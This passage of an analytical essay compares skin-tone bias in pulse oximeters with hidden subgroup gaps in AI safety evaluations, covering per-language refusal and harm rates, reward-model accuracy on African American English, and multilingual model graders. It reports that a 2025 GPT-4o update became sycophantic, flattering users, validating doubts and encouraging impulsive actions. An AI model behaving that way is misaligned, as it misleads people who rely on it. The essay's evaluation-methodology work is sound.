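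The effect on missed hypoxemia was much larger. The false negative rate here is the share of readings above 94% among patients whose true saturation was 92% or lower. The guidance would not have prompted a patient at home with such a reading to seek help. The rate was 5.3 to 35.3 percentage points higher in dark skin than in light skin, depending on the oximeter. The oximeter with the largest gap missed 62.2% of cases in dark skin and 26.9% in light skin. The five devices were 2.3 to 7.1 times as likely to miss a case in dark skin as in light skin.

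False alarms were less common in dark skin. BMJ Group noted in its press release that patients with lighter skin may therefore receive unnecessary treatment. Martin and colleagues reject the "simplistic view" that oximeters just work worse in darker skin. Patients with darker skin are more exposed to missed cases, which are usually more dangerous than false alarms.

As in the 2020 Michigan study, the oximeters also tended to be worse at telling low saturations from acceptable ones in patients with darker skin, so a higher threshold for those patients probably wouldn't make the device as useful for them as for patients with lighter skin.

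EXAKT tested cheap home devices, so its results may not apply to hospital oximeters. The participants were intensive care patients, whose poor circulation may have made the effect of skin tone larger than it would be at home. Only 95 of the 5,656 blood samples showed a saturation below 88%, so the estimates of occult hypoxemia were imprecise, although they too tended to rise with darker skin. But the study had a large, diverse sample and objective skin measurements, and ARMS still did not reflect the difference in missed cases.

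### Pooled rates for AI models

A developer that reports one harm rate or refusal rate for all users pools its groups in the same way. If the overall failure rate is p and a group supplies a share w of the test cases, the group's failure rate still can't exceed p/w. That limit can be reassuring when the group is large and the overall rate is very low.

With the consumer site's system prompt, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of acceptable requests. If each of the seven test languages had the same number of prompts, the refusal rate in any one language was at most 2.4%. On harmful requests without the system prompt, the overall failure rate was 5.33%, so the rate in a single language could have been as high as about 37%. If a group supplied only 1% of those prompts, the model could have failed on every prompt from that group and still had the same overall rate.

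Anthropic had published rates for each language in its February 2026 system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows three of the languages and the overall result. The last column averages the share of harmful requests handled safely and the share of acceptable requests answered.

| Language | Harmful responses to harmful requests | Refusals of acceptable requests | Average success rate |
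|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89% | 0.37% | 99.37% |
| Arabic | 0.13% | 1.09% | 99.39% |
| Hindi | 0.22% | 1.06% | 99.36% |
| All seven | 0.36% | 0.68% | 99.48% |

The average is almost the same in all three languages, but the errors in English and Arabic go in opposite directions. The model was about seven times as likely to respond harmfully in English as in Arabic, and about three times as likely to refuse an acceptable request in Arabic as in English. A single score for "correct behavior" would not show this difference, just as ARMS does not show the direction of an oximeter's error.

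Anthropic reported the two kinds of error separately, so readers could see the pattern. It called the differences in harmful responses minimal and suggested that the model was slightly more cautious on sensitive subjects in some languages. Both judgments are reasonable for rates this low. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which describes the joint test by government institutes, also reports the rates of acceptable answers and refusals separately.

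In September, however, Anthropic gave only rates pooled across languages for Fable 5.1. This made no difference for refusals without the system prompt, because the overall rate was zero and so was the rate in every language. For harmful requests, the failure rate was about 15 times as high as in the Opus 4.6 card, though the prompts and settings weren't identical. At that higher rate, a breakdown by language would have been more informative than it was in February.

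In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also considers both kinds of error. It reports a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely without refusing more harmless ones. Astra could achieve this overall and still do worse than Sol for some groups of users. OpenAI does single out one group, reporting that Astra applies age-appropriate limits more consistently for users under 18.

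An average quality score can also hide answers that miss a minimum requirement. HealthBench grades answers against more than 48,000 criteria written by doctors, about ten per health conversation. Fable 5.1's raw score was 66.7%. An answer can earn most of its points for being clear and accurate but leave out the advice to call an ambulance. A rubric can give that advice extra weight, but an average over thousands of answers still doesn't show how many omitted it. Anthropic's pass-or-fail rule is stricter because one serious lapse fails the whole conversation, however good the rest is.

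### Approval as a pass mark

Developers also judge models by how much people like them, and an average preference can hide disagreement between groups. Suppose 80% of users are under 55 and choose model A over model B 60% of the time, while older users choose B 70% of the time. Overall, users choose A 54% of the time, and a developer that looks only at that total will give older users the model they like less.

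Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, measured such differences with 23,404 participants in the US and UK. Each participant chose a topic, talked to two unnamed models at once for at least three turns, and picked the better one. The researchers ranked 28 models and weighted the results to match census data. Among people aged 18 to 34, Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first in the US and second in the UK. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the US and tenth in the UK.

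On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. These differences can exaggerate the disagreement, because many of the models had nearly equal scores. Census weighting makes the overall ranking represent the population better, but a majority can still outvote everyone else.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) found considerable disagreement between groups in votes from LMArena, a public site where people compare models. It calculated how often two groups would prefer different models from the same pair.

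Preferences are also a poor measure of safety. When Petrova and colleagues asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the comparisons were ties. Ordinary conversations seldom give people a reason to notice a difference.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. Good approval figures contributed to this mistake. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began reversing it three days later.

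OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release the update. Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. So did a trial with a small share of users, which OpenAI judged by aggregate measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users in the trial seemed to like the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

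In the update, OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded the model in training. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In the trial, OpenAI then used the same kind of ratings as evidence that the update was an improvement. If a model learns in training to win approval by flattering people, a test that measures approval will tend to rate it a success.

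This case shows that an aggregate signal can be weak. It doesn't prove a subgroup failure, because OpenAI reported no results by group and described a change toward users in general. Splitting the ratings by group might not have helped, because someone whose false belief the model had just confirmed could easily have pressed thumbs-up. Like ARMS, the ratings combined things that testers needed to separate, in this case answers people liked because they were helpful and answers people liked because they were flattering.

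The harm may have been uneven. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the update, noted that no single default could suit all 500 million weekly users. Someone thinking of stopping a medication has more to lose from an agreeable answer than someone choosing a paint color. But OpenAI published no measurements of who was affected or how badly. It did promise to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good.

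### Averages and worst groups in recent tests

Several recent evaluations report enough detail to compare the average with the worst group. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages, using country-specific cases. It measured how often attacks on the models' safeguards succeeded and how often the models showed cultural sensitivity. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) sent 75 harmful prompts to a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in each of six languages. The table also includes knowledge scores from Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page, which gives each model's score in 14 other languages as a percentage of its English score.

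| Test | Average over languages | Worst language |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, *XL-SafetyBench* | 44.8% | Arabic, 57.0% |
| Cultural sensitivity, *XL-SafetyBench* | 49.9% | Hindi, 37.7% |
| Unsafe answers, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* | 7–8% | Swahili and Bengali, 10.7% |
| Knowledge, Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic | 96.3% of English | Yoruba, 87.0% |
| Knowledge, Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic | 99.4% of English | Yoruba, 98.5% |

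The Llama result illustrates why English alone is a poor guide. Out of 75 prompts per language, the model gave no unsafe answers in English but between five and eight in each of the other five languages. The differences among those five could easily be chance, but the gap between them and English is unlikely to be (p = 0.0013). Part of that gap may still come from the test itself, because the prompts were machine-translated and a small AI classifier judged the answers, and nobody checked the classifier's accuracy in each language.

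The knowledge scores show that a gap can shrink as models improve. Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models now available, does nearly as well in Yoruba as in English. Haiku 5.5, a smaller model in the same family, has a larger gap between the two languages, which is hard to see from its average of 96.3%. A result for a company's best model therefore isn't good evidence about its smaller models, which many users may be talking to.

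High knowledge scores don't guarantee safe behavior in the same language. In *XL-SafetyBench*, average knowledge scores ranged only from 84% to 89%, while attack success rates ranged from 34.5% in English to 57.0% in Arabic. After the researchers removed average differences between models and between languages, knowledge had almost no correlation with successful attacks (r = −0.03). They caution that their results can't separate the effect of a language from that of the country the cases describe.

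Scores averaged over topics have the same weakness. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found an average safety score of 73.2% over ten areas of harm. The six best models all averaged more than 83%, but none gave safe answers to more than half of the prompts on privacy and impersonation. This is a gap between topics, but it could become a gap between users if certain people are more likely to be impersonated, or to need help with it.

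In some tests, the averaging happens inside the grader. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice on health and money, using questions based on Reddit posts. An AI grader scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, both for a generic user and for particular users with low, medium or high vulnerability. People with professional experience in health or finance wrote the particular users' profiles, which included details such as debt, isolation and chronic illness.

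The answers scored about 5, or "safe", for the generic user and 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability. For highly vulnerable users, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For instance, advice to eat less and exercise more may suit most people but endanger someone recovering from anorexia. Sorting the generic scores by group afterwards wouldn't reveal the problem, because the grader assigned them without information about the user.

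Kempermann and colleagues then included as many as five facts about the user with each question, so that the models could adjust their advice. In one version they chose the facts that ordinary users thought they were most likely to mention, and in another the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither version fully closed the gap.

The size of the drop is uncertain because the researchers used one grader, OpenAI's o3, and didn't formally check its scores against human experts' scores. Describing a user as ill, poor and isolated may also lead a grader to give a lower score regardless of the advice. The effect appeared with all three models and on both subjects, but the same grader scored them all, so this consistency doesn't rule out a fault in the grader.

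### What the alternatives can miss

A worst-group score replaces the average with the result for the group that fares worst, so good results for other groups can't compensate. The score still depends on the underlying measure, and in the worked example the worst-group ARMS is 2.8, so the oximeter passes. The score also depends on which groups the testers define, and each group's result is itself an average. A result for "dark skin" combines people with good and poor circulation, and a result for "Arabic" combines teenagers and doctors.

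Chance also affects the worst-group score more than the average. The more groups a developer tests, the worse the worst one will tend to look, which gives the developer a reason to test fewer.

Which group does worst can also depend on what is tested. In *XL-SafetyBench*, Arabic was the worst language for attacks and Hindi was the worst for cultural sensitivity, although Hindi was better than average on attacks. A developer that published only one worst-group score could choose which of these problems to reveal.

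A group false negative rate reflects both the direction of the error and the decision threshold. For an AI model, it could be the share of conversations with suicidal users in which the model failed to recognize the danger, calculated separately for teenagers and adults. EXAKT's false negative rates revealed failures that ARMS didn't. But the rate leaves out false alarms, so a manufacturer could improve it by making the oximeter read lower for everyone. A model could likewise miss fewer suicidal users by treating every sad message as an emergency.

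The false negative rate also depends on how hard the cases are to detect. An oximeter with no bias and an SD of 2 points will show 92% or more for 31% of patients whose true saturation is 91%, but for only 0.1% of those at 86%. If one group's hypoxemic patients mostly have mild cases and another's mostly have severe ones, the groups' false negative rates will differ widely even if the device has the same bias and SD in both. Martin and colleagues adjusted for true saturation for this reason. AI testers would have to match the groups' conversations on how openly the user expresses distress, which is harder to measure than saturation.

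The third option is to set a limit in advance on the gap between groups, called a non-disparity margin. A small gap doesn't show that any group fares well, since a model that fails 20% of the time in every group has no gap. A gap can also shrink because the better-served group gets worse. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the highest refusal rate for acceptable requests in any language fell from 1.49% (Hindi) to 1.09% (Arabic), while the English rate rose from 0.22% to 0.37%. The gap between English and the worst language narrowed by 0.55 percentage points, and more than a quarter of that came from the rise in English. Anthropic gave no error bars for individual languages, so the rise may be due to chance.

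A margin also needs the right measure. The 1.5-point difference at the top of EXAKT's range would still pass FDA's proposed limit on differences in bias. Counting failures instead of successes can also change how large a gap looks. Opus 4.6 responded safely to 99.11% of harmful requests in English and 99.87% in Arabic, rates that look nearly equal. The failure rates are 0.89% and 0.13%, which differ about sevenfold. But ratios can make a small gap look large, since one failure in 10,000 and seven in 10,000 also differ sevenfold.

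Testers can address some of these weaknesses by limiting both kinds of error in every group. For the oximeter in the worked example, suppose it may miss at most 5% of patients at a true 88%, by showing 92% or more, and raise false alarms for at most 10% of patients at a true 95%, by showing less than 92%. As built, it exceeds the limit on misses in dark-skinned patients. If the manufacturer lowers every reading by 2 points, misses in dark-skinned patients fall to 2.3%, but false alarms in light-skinned patients rise to 31%. Lowering every reading by 1 point breaks both limits, and no other uniform adjustment satisfies both, so the manufacturer would have to make the device read more alike in the two groups.

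A developer faces a similar constraint when it makes a model more cautious for everyone. With Opus 4.6, extra caution might have reduced harmful responses in English, where they were most common. It would probably also have increased refusals in Arabic and Hindi, where the model already refused acceptable requests most often.

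## Calibration and the standard of truth

An oximeter can contain an error before anyone tests it, because manufacturers build its lookup table from measurements on a particular group of people. If skin pigment changes the optical signal, the table will be wrong for people whose skin differs from that group's. Developers create a similar dependence when they train an AI model on the preferences of a particular group of raters. The oximeter's error is easier to find, because testers can compare its readings with blood measurements that skin can't affect. But the people and models that judge an AI model's behavior may make the same mistakes it does.

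### From two lights to a percentage

At each color, the light reaching the detector has a large steady part, called DC, and a small part that varies with the heartbeat, called AC. The oximeter divides AC by DC for each color, then divides the red result by the infrared one:

R = (AC/DC red) ÷ (AC/DC infrared).

If the red light varies by 1.6% with each heartbeat and the infrared light by 2%, R is 0.80. A textbook approximation converts this into a saturation:

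SpO2 ≈ 110 − 25R.

An R of 0.40 gives a reading of 100%, 0.80 gives 90% and 1.00 gives 85%. If pigment lowers R from 0.80 to 0.72, the reading rises from 90% to 92%, although nothing in the patient's blood has changed. A doctor who starts treatment below 92% would treat the patient at the first reading but not at the second.

Manufacturers use their own calibration curve instead of the textbook line. They lower volunteers' oxygen saturation, record R alongside the SaO2 of each blood sample, and fit the curve to these pairs. *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models* (Chan, Rathod and Franklin, 2025) describes the usual curve as a straight line or a quadratic equation whose coefficients come from regression. The coefficients therefore reflect the relationship between R and SaO2 in those volunteers.

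There is little public evidence about who the calibration volunteers were. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* states that manufacturers calibrated many commercial oximeters mainly on people with light skin, but it cites no source, and four of its five authors worked for a company developing a rival device. FDA's review of past submissions doesn't settle the question because it covers tests of finished oximeters, not the measurements used to make their calibration curves. The claim is still plausible, because manufacturers needed so few dark-skinned volunteers for those tests.

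Adding dark-skinned volunteers to the calibration group wouldn't remove the error either. Suppose R is 0.08 lower in dark skin at the same SaO2, and 20% of the volunteers have dark skin. A curve fitted to everyone will read about 1.6 points too high in dark skin and 0.4 points too low in light skin. The average error is zero, so a later test on the same mix would find no overall bias. Equal numbers of each would split the error evenly, at 1 point in each direction, but a single curve still couldn't be accurate for both groups.

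### How pigment could change the ratio

Oximeters read differently in dark skin, even though dividing AC by DC should cancel the effect of skin. Skin doesn't pulse, so if pigment blocks half of the red light, AC and DC both fall by half and their ratio stays the same. Researchers have proposed more than one explanation for the difference in readings.

Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, studied the effect in two pigs with patches of dark and light skin. They placed sensors on neighboring patches, or on one dark ear and one light ear, and lowered the pig's oxygen saturation from 100% to about 70% while taking blood from an artery. Both sensors measured the same animal at the same moment, which removes the differences in illness and blood chemistry that complicate comparisons between patients.

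As saturation fell, R rose less steeply in dark skin than in light skin. The pulsing part of the red signal responded less to the loss of oxygen, while the infrared signal was largely unaffected. The smaller rise in R would explain why the error grows at low saturations. Suppose an oximeter follows the textbook line and is correct at 97%, but in dark skin R rises only 90% as much as it should below that point. The oximeter then reads 90.7% at a true 90%, 81.7% at a true 80% and 72.7% at a true 70%.

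Two pigs are a small sample, and the researchers had to discard one of the four rounds of measurement because the sensors came loose. They also used the same light intensity on both kinds of skin, so the signal from dark skin was weaker. Their sensors read reflected light, whereas most finger clips read light that has passed through the finger.

The laser study offers a specific cause. An oximeter's red light comes from a light-emitting diode (LED), whose output can span more than 80 nanometers. Melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths in that range more strongly, so the light that gets through has a slightly longer average wavelength. Hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs much less of this longer-wavelength red light. The oximeter therefore detects less absorption than it should, R falls, and the reading rises. The effect is small when almost all the hemoglobin carries oxygen and grows as saturation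 falls. The infrared signal is barely affected because absorption there changes little with wavelength.

To test this, the researchers pumped human blood through artificial fingers and put a glass slide coated with nail polish in the light's path. The polish, which absorbs light in a pattern similar to melanin's, shifted the red light by about 7 nanometers. A conventional oximeter then read too high at low saturations, while the readings from a laser prototype, whose red light spans less than 1 nanometer, didn't change.

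They also ran a desaturation study on nine volunteers with very dark skin and nine with very light skin. On average, a Medtronic oximeter read 3.25 points too high in the dark-skinned group and 1.03 points too high in the light-skinned group. A Masimo oximeter read 3.07 and 2.27 points too high, respectively. The laser prototype's bias was 0.26 points in dark skin and −0.01 in light skin. Eighteen people are too few to show that lasers remove the error, and they excluded readings taken when blood flow in the finger was low, a condition that seems to make the error worse.

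Chan and colleagues' simulation is hard to reconcile with the LED explanation. It modeled light passing through six layers of skin, with a single red wavelength and a single infrared one, so there was no spread of wavelengths for melanin to distort. R still fell as melanin increased. Another possible cause is a difference in the paths the light takes. Oximeters rely on red and infrared light traveling similar paths through everyone's tissue, but they may not do so when melanin absorbs and scatters the two colors differently.

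But the simulation placed the light source and detector so close together that little light reached the deeper layers of skin. With a curve fitted to the lightest skin, the worst error was about 47%, far larger than anything in the studies of real patients. The simulation is better evidence that single wavelengths don't guarantee a correct reading than of how large the effect would be in a finger clip.

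The remedy depends on the answer. If the spread of LED light is the whole cause, lasers should fix the problem. If light paths matter too, the oximeter might also have to measure pigment and adjust for it. Chan and colleagues added a melanin term to their curve and reduced the worst error to about 3%, although they tested the new curve on the same simulated data they had used to fit it. They estimate that the melanin measurement would have to be accurate to within 5%, which is hard to achieve because skin color varies so much around a single finger.

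### The chain from raters to graders

Developers of AI models also fit their product to measurements taken from a group of people. Paid raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers to prompts, and then trains the main model to produce answers that score highly. Before release, an AI grader may judge the main model's answers.

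In the standard method, a reward model with scores r_A and r_B for two answers predicts that a rater will prefer answer A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Suppose a group supplies 10% of the comparisons and prefers B 80% of the time, while everyone else prefers A 75% of the time. Overall, raters choose A 69.5% of the time, so the reward model learns to score A about 0.82 higher than B. If the prompt doesn't indicate the user's group, training will push the main model toward A for everyone. The single score fits the larger group better, as an oximeter's single curve does.

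Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the raters' choices, and many also use judgments from AI models. Both methods still depend on whose preferences developers used at the start. The public knows little more about these people than about the volunteers whose measurements were used to make oximeter calibration curves. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) reports that most reward datasets come with limited information about who supplied the judgments.

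### Raters who disagree about safety

Two earlier projects collected enough judgments to show that the choice of raters matters. For DICES, published in 2023, Aroyo and colleagues at Google asked unusually many people to rate the same chatbot conversations for safety. In one part, more than 100 US raters judged each of 350 conversations. Researchers can use that many ratings to separate group differences from individual taste, which they could not do with three or four raters per conversation. Researchers analyzing such ratings found that race or ethnicity and gender influenced them in combination, so averages for women or for Asian raters could hide a difference specific to Asian women.

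PRISM, by Kirk and colleagues (2024), recorded about 8,000 conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. People in different regions ranked the models differently, and so did different age groups in the 2026 study by Petrova and colleagues. Both studies measured which answers people liked, not which they considered dangerous.

Raters also make mistakes. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that human reviewers in the joint test by government institutes sometimes changed their verdict when they saw the same prompt again. Some disagreement is therefore noise that will average out with more ratings. Consistent differences between groups will remain however many ratings are collected, and the average will give more weight to the group with more raters.

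Unfamiliarity with how someone writes can have the same effect. Mire and colleagues cite earlier research in which tweets in African American English were more likely to be labeled "offensive". A model trained on such labels can learn to treat an ordinary feature of the dialect as a sign of hostility.

### Reward models and African American English

Mire and colleagues tested whether reward models judge answers equally well in two varieties of English. They started with 1,843 examples from a public benchmark, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. Software then rewrote the prompts and answers in African American English, using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. A reward model is correct when it scores the better answer higher.

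All 17 reward models were less accurate on the African American English versions. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. In one example, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher when the prompt was in standard English, but scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher when the prompt left out the word "is", as speakers of the dialect often do. In another, a user asked where to have a sick dog put down. A reward model scored a sympathetic, useful answer above a refusal when the question was in standard English, but did the reverse when it was in African American English.

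Most of this evidence comes from rewritten text. All 17 models scored standard English answers higher than the same answers rewritten in African American English. But on about 2,400 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models scored the standard version higher, nine scored the African American English version higher, and two showed no significant difference. The models may have been reacting to unnatural features of the rewritten text, or the human-written pairs, mostly social media posts without a prompt, may have been too unlike the text reward models normally score. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so the drop in accuracy is better established than a general tendency to score the dialect lower.

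The reward models also gave higher scores to answers in standard English when the prompt was in African American English. This may not be a fault, since Mire and colleagues mention a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A drop in accuracy is harder to defend, because no user benefits when a reward model prefers the worse answer.

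The experiment tested publicly available reward models, and large companies' private ones may do better. It also did not measure how much of the fault would pass into a model trained on the scores. A reward model that is 80% accurate in standard English and 76% accurate in African American English still gives useful guidance in both, but training on it would correct mistakes less reliably in African American English.

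### Model graders outside English

Whether the final evaluation catches faults from earlier in the chain depends on the grader. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used model graders across several languages or in languages with little training data. Twenty-three checked the grader against human judgments or known correct answers in at least one language. Eight did not check the grader at all, including three that graded text in languages such as Nepali and Yoruba.

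Some of the checks missed the groups that needed checking. One team built a grader for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English, where suitable data already existed. This is like testing an oximeter only on people with light skin.

Simple agreement can make a grader look more reliable than it is. If two graders each mark 95% of answers as safe, entirely at random, they will agree 90.5% of the time. Researchers therefore use measures such as kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

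κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured whether graders gave the same verdict on the same material in different languages. They reported agreement as kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The best grader, GPT-4o, had a kappa of 0.54 on one task with yes-or-no verdicts and 0.32 on another that required a grade. Training a grader on more languages didn't reliably help.

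More recent studies have compared graders with people and found better results. *IndicSafe* (2026) used GPT-4o to judge the safety of answers in 12 South Asian languages. Bilingual reviewers checked 5% of the verdicts, and the kappa was about 0.64, which is substantial agreement but leaves the grader far from interchangeable with a human. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), three newer models voted on whether each answer was harmful, and the majority agreed with human labels about 94% of the time. The researchers checked equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so chance agreement was about 50% and the kappa would be close to 0.9. This is strong evidence that graders can work outside English. But the figure is an average over languages, so agreement in the worst language could be much lower, and deciding whether an answer is harmful is easier than most judgments about behavior.

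The subject also makes a difference. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six graders the same answers in English, French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Some answers responded to prompts about topics such as violence and crime. Others gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or helped with automated decisions about people. The table shows how consistently each grader judged safety across the six languages, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Simple agreement is in parentheses.

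| Grader | Violence and crime | Advice and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 (95%) | 0.46 (87%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 (97%) | 0.51 (98%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 (94%) | 0.58 (80%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.75 (95%) | 0.29 (99%) |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.50 (85%) | Undefined (100%) |
| Command A | 0.37 (95%) | 0.09 (99%) |

Every grader scored on both violence and advice was less consistent on advice. Command A's verdicts on advice matched 99% of the time, but its alpha was near zero because it gave almost every answer the same verdict. On the few answers where its verdict varied, the language seems to have mattered more than the content. Alpha is unstable when one verdict is this common, and the researchers used machine translation, which may have changed the meaning of some answers. Even so, the results suggest that a grader validated on violent content needs a separate check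 before anyone uses it on financial or medical advice.

Models also refuse differently in different languages. Reviewers in the institutes' joint test found that models avoided direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where bluntness can seem rude. In Telugu, Kiswahili and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by partial instructions for doing harm. Graders could therefore fail a polite refusal because it is indirect, or pass harmful instructions because they come with a warning.

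Such errors can hide a gap between languages. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, and a grader flags a share s of the harmful answers and a share f of the harmless ones, the measured rate is

ps + (1 − p)f.

Suppose 1% of a model's English answers are harmful, and the grader flags 95% of them along with 0.5% of the harmless ones. The measured rate is 1.4%. In Telugu, 3% of answers are harmful, but the grader flags only 40% of them and 0.2% of the harmless ones. The measured rate is again 1.4%, so a developer that published results for each language would report no gap, even though harmful answers are three times as common in Telugu. The survey describes a bias that could produce this pattern. When human opinions differed, GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did, most of all in languages with little training data or a non-Latin script.

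### A check from outside

Oximetry has a reference standard that doesn't depend on the method being tested. A CO-oximeter measures drawn blood, so skin pigment isn't in the light's path. The analyzer can be wrong, but there's no reason to expect its errors to vary with the patient's skin color. Researchers could therefore detect the oximeter's error by comparing enough readings from dark-skinned patients with blood samples, as they did in 1990.

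A model grader is not an independent check if it has the same fault as the model it judges. If a model gives dangerous advice in 5% of conversations in some dialect because it misunderstands a common phrase, a grader that misunderstands the phrase in the same way will pass all of those conversations. The measured failure rate will be zero whether the developer tests 20 conversations or 20,000, because a larger sample reduces chance error but not an error shared by the model and its grader.

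Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiment includes a possible case. GPT-4o Mini wrote all the answers that the graders judged. When it graded its own advice, it gave the same safety verdict on every answer in every language. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of that advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it at all. GPT-4o Mini may have missed faults in its own answers, or Haiku may have been too strict. The experiment had no reference answers, so we can't tell from the disagreement alone which was right.

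Using a different company's model as the grader, as the institutes did, reduces the effect of models favoring their own writing. But models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they may still share gaps in their knowledge of a dialect or culture. Consistency also doesn't prove accuracy, because, as *When Languages Disagree* (2026) points out, a grader can give the same wrong verdict in every language. The paper also tested voting across languages, which raised accuracy by about a point on four of six datasets and lowered it by about 10 and 17 points on the other two.

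Testers can check some AI behavior independently, by running the code a model wrote or looking up the dose it recommended. For tone, misunderstanding and harm, the closest substitute for such a check is a reviewer who speaks the user's language or dialect and knows the situation. The survey recommends comparing graders' judgments with those of such reviewers in every language tested, at least on a small sample, and describing who the reviewers were.

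The reviewers have to read answers that the grader passed as well as those it flagged, because otherwise they can't find the harmful answers it missed. This takes a lot of reading. If 3% of answers in Telugu are harmful, reviewers would have to read about 1,700 to find 50 harmful ones. If the grader had flagged 40 of those 50, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%.

More careful checking can't resolve every disagreement. A patient has one SaO2 at a given moment, whoever measures it, but people from two groups can understand an AI's answer and still disagree about whether it is acceptable. The developer then has to decide whose judgment counts, and reporting only the majority's verdict hides that decision. Publishing each group's verdicts would at least let readers see where the groups differ.

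### When the instrument becomes the standard

An error can spread further when testers use a flawed instrument as the reference for another test, as sleep clinics do with oximeters. The clinics diagnose sleep apnea by counting how often a person's breathing stops or weakens each hour. Under one common rule, weakened breathing counts only if airflow falls by at least 30% and SpO2 drops by at least 4%. Medicare and many private insurers in the US use only this rule, according to *Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis*.

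In November 2026, Azarbarzin and colleagues reported a shortfall of about 20% in qualifying events for Black participants, which is large enough to change a diagnosis. Doctors usually diagnose sleep apnea at five or more events per hour. If a patient's true count is six, all of them partial reductions in breathing, a 20% shortfall lowers the count to 4.8, and the patient's result is normal. In this case, an oximeter error of a point or two leads to a missed diagnosis, and the error can't be seen in the final score.

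The sleep clinic can't check for this error in its own records because it doesn't take arterial blood during the night. *Disparities in objective sleep measures among individuals who have undergone polysomnographic studies* reports that, after adjustment for other differences, average measured saturation during sleep was 1.6 points higher in Black patients than in White patients. The Black patients may have had more oxygen in their blood, or the oximeters may have read too high, and the sleep recordings can't distinguish between these explanations.

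Azarbarzin's team detected the gap using airflow and heart rate, which don't depend on the oximeter's saturation reading. According to Healthcare in Europe, Azarbarzin doesn't propose different diagnostic thresholds by race and argues that the measurements need to be accurate for everyone. Some evidence suggests the effect on diagnosis isn't large. An alternative diagnostic rule counts a drop of only 3%, or a brief awakening without any drop. If oximeters were understating the drops in Black patients, this rule should add more diagnoses among them than among White patients. However, *Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis* found that the effect of the choice of rule on diagnosis differed by sex but not by race.

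AI researchers already use model graders as the standard for other tests. The survey describes a project in 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yoruba, in which Thakur and colleagues treated a model grader's preferences as the correct answers without comparing them with human judgments. Any cheaper grader trained to reproduce those preferences would score well by copying the original grader's mistakes. Heart rate provided a second check in the sleep study, but for these languages that check would have to come from people who speak them.

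## Test conditions that differ from use

Some failures occur only in a particular group under a particular condition. A test that includes the group but not the condition will miss them, however large its sample or good its reference standard. Manufacturers test oximeters on healthy people who sit still, often with warmed hands, but hospitals use them on patients who may be cold, restless or in shock. Conditions change in a similar way when AI models move from complete, well-written test prompts to conversations with the public.

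### Still hands and warm fingers

In the laboratory, an oximeter can get help that someone shivering at home with pneumonia would not have. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in a Commercial Smartphone and Smartwatch Device*, Browne, Bernstein and Bickler (2025) tested the oximeters built into a Samsung phone and watch. They followed FDA's procedure with 24 healthy non-smokers aged 21 to 46, who kept their hands still on arm boards. A silicone boot held the finger against the phone, and a technician adjusted the watch strap until the signal was good. The researchers analyzed only samples taken while SpO2 was steady, and dropped 46 readings that arrived more than 15 seconds late. The phone's ARMS was 2.6% and the watch's was 1.8%, both within the 3% limit.

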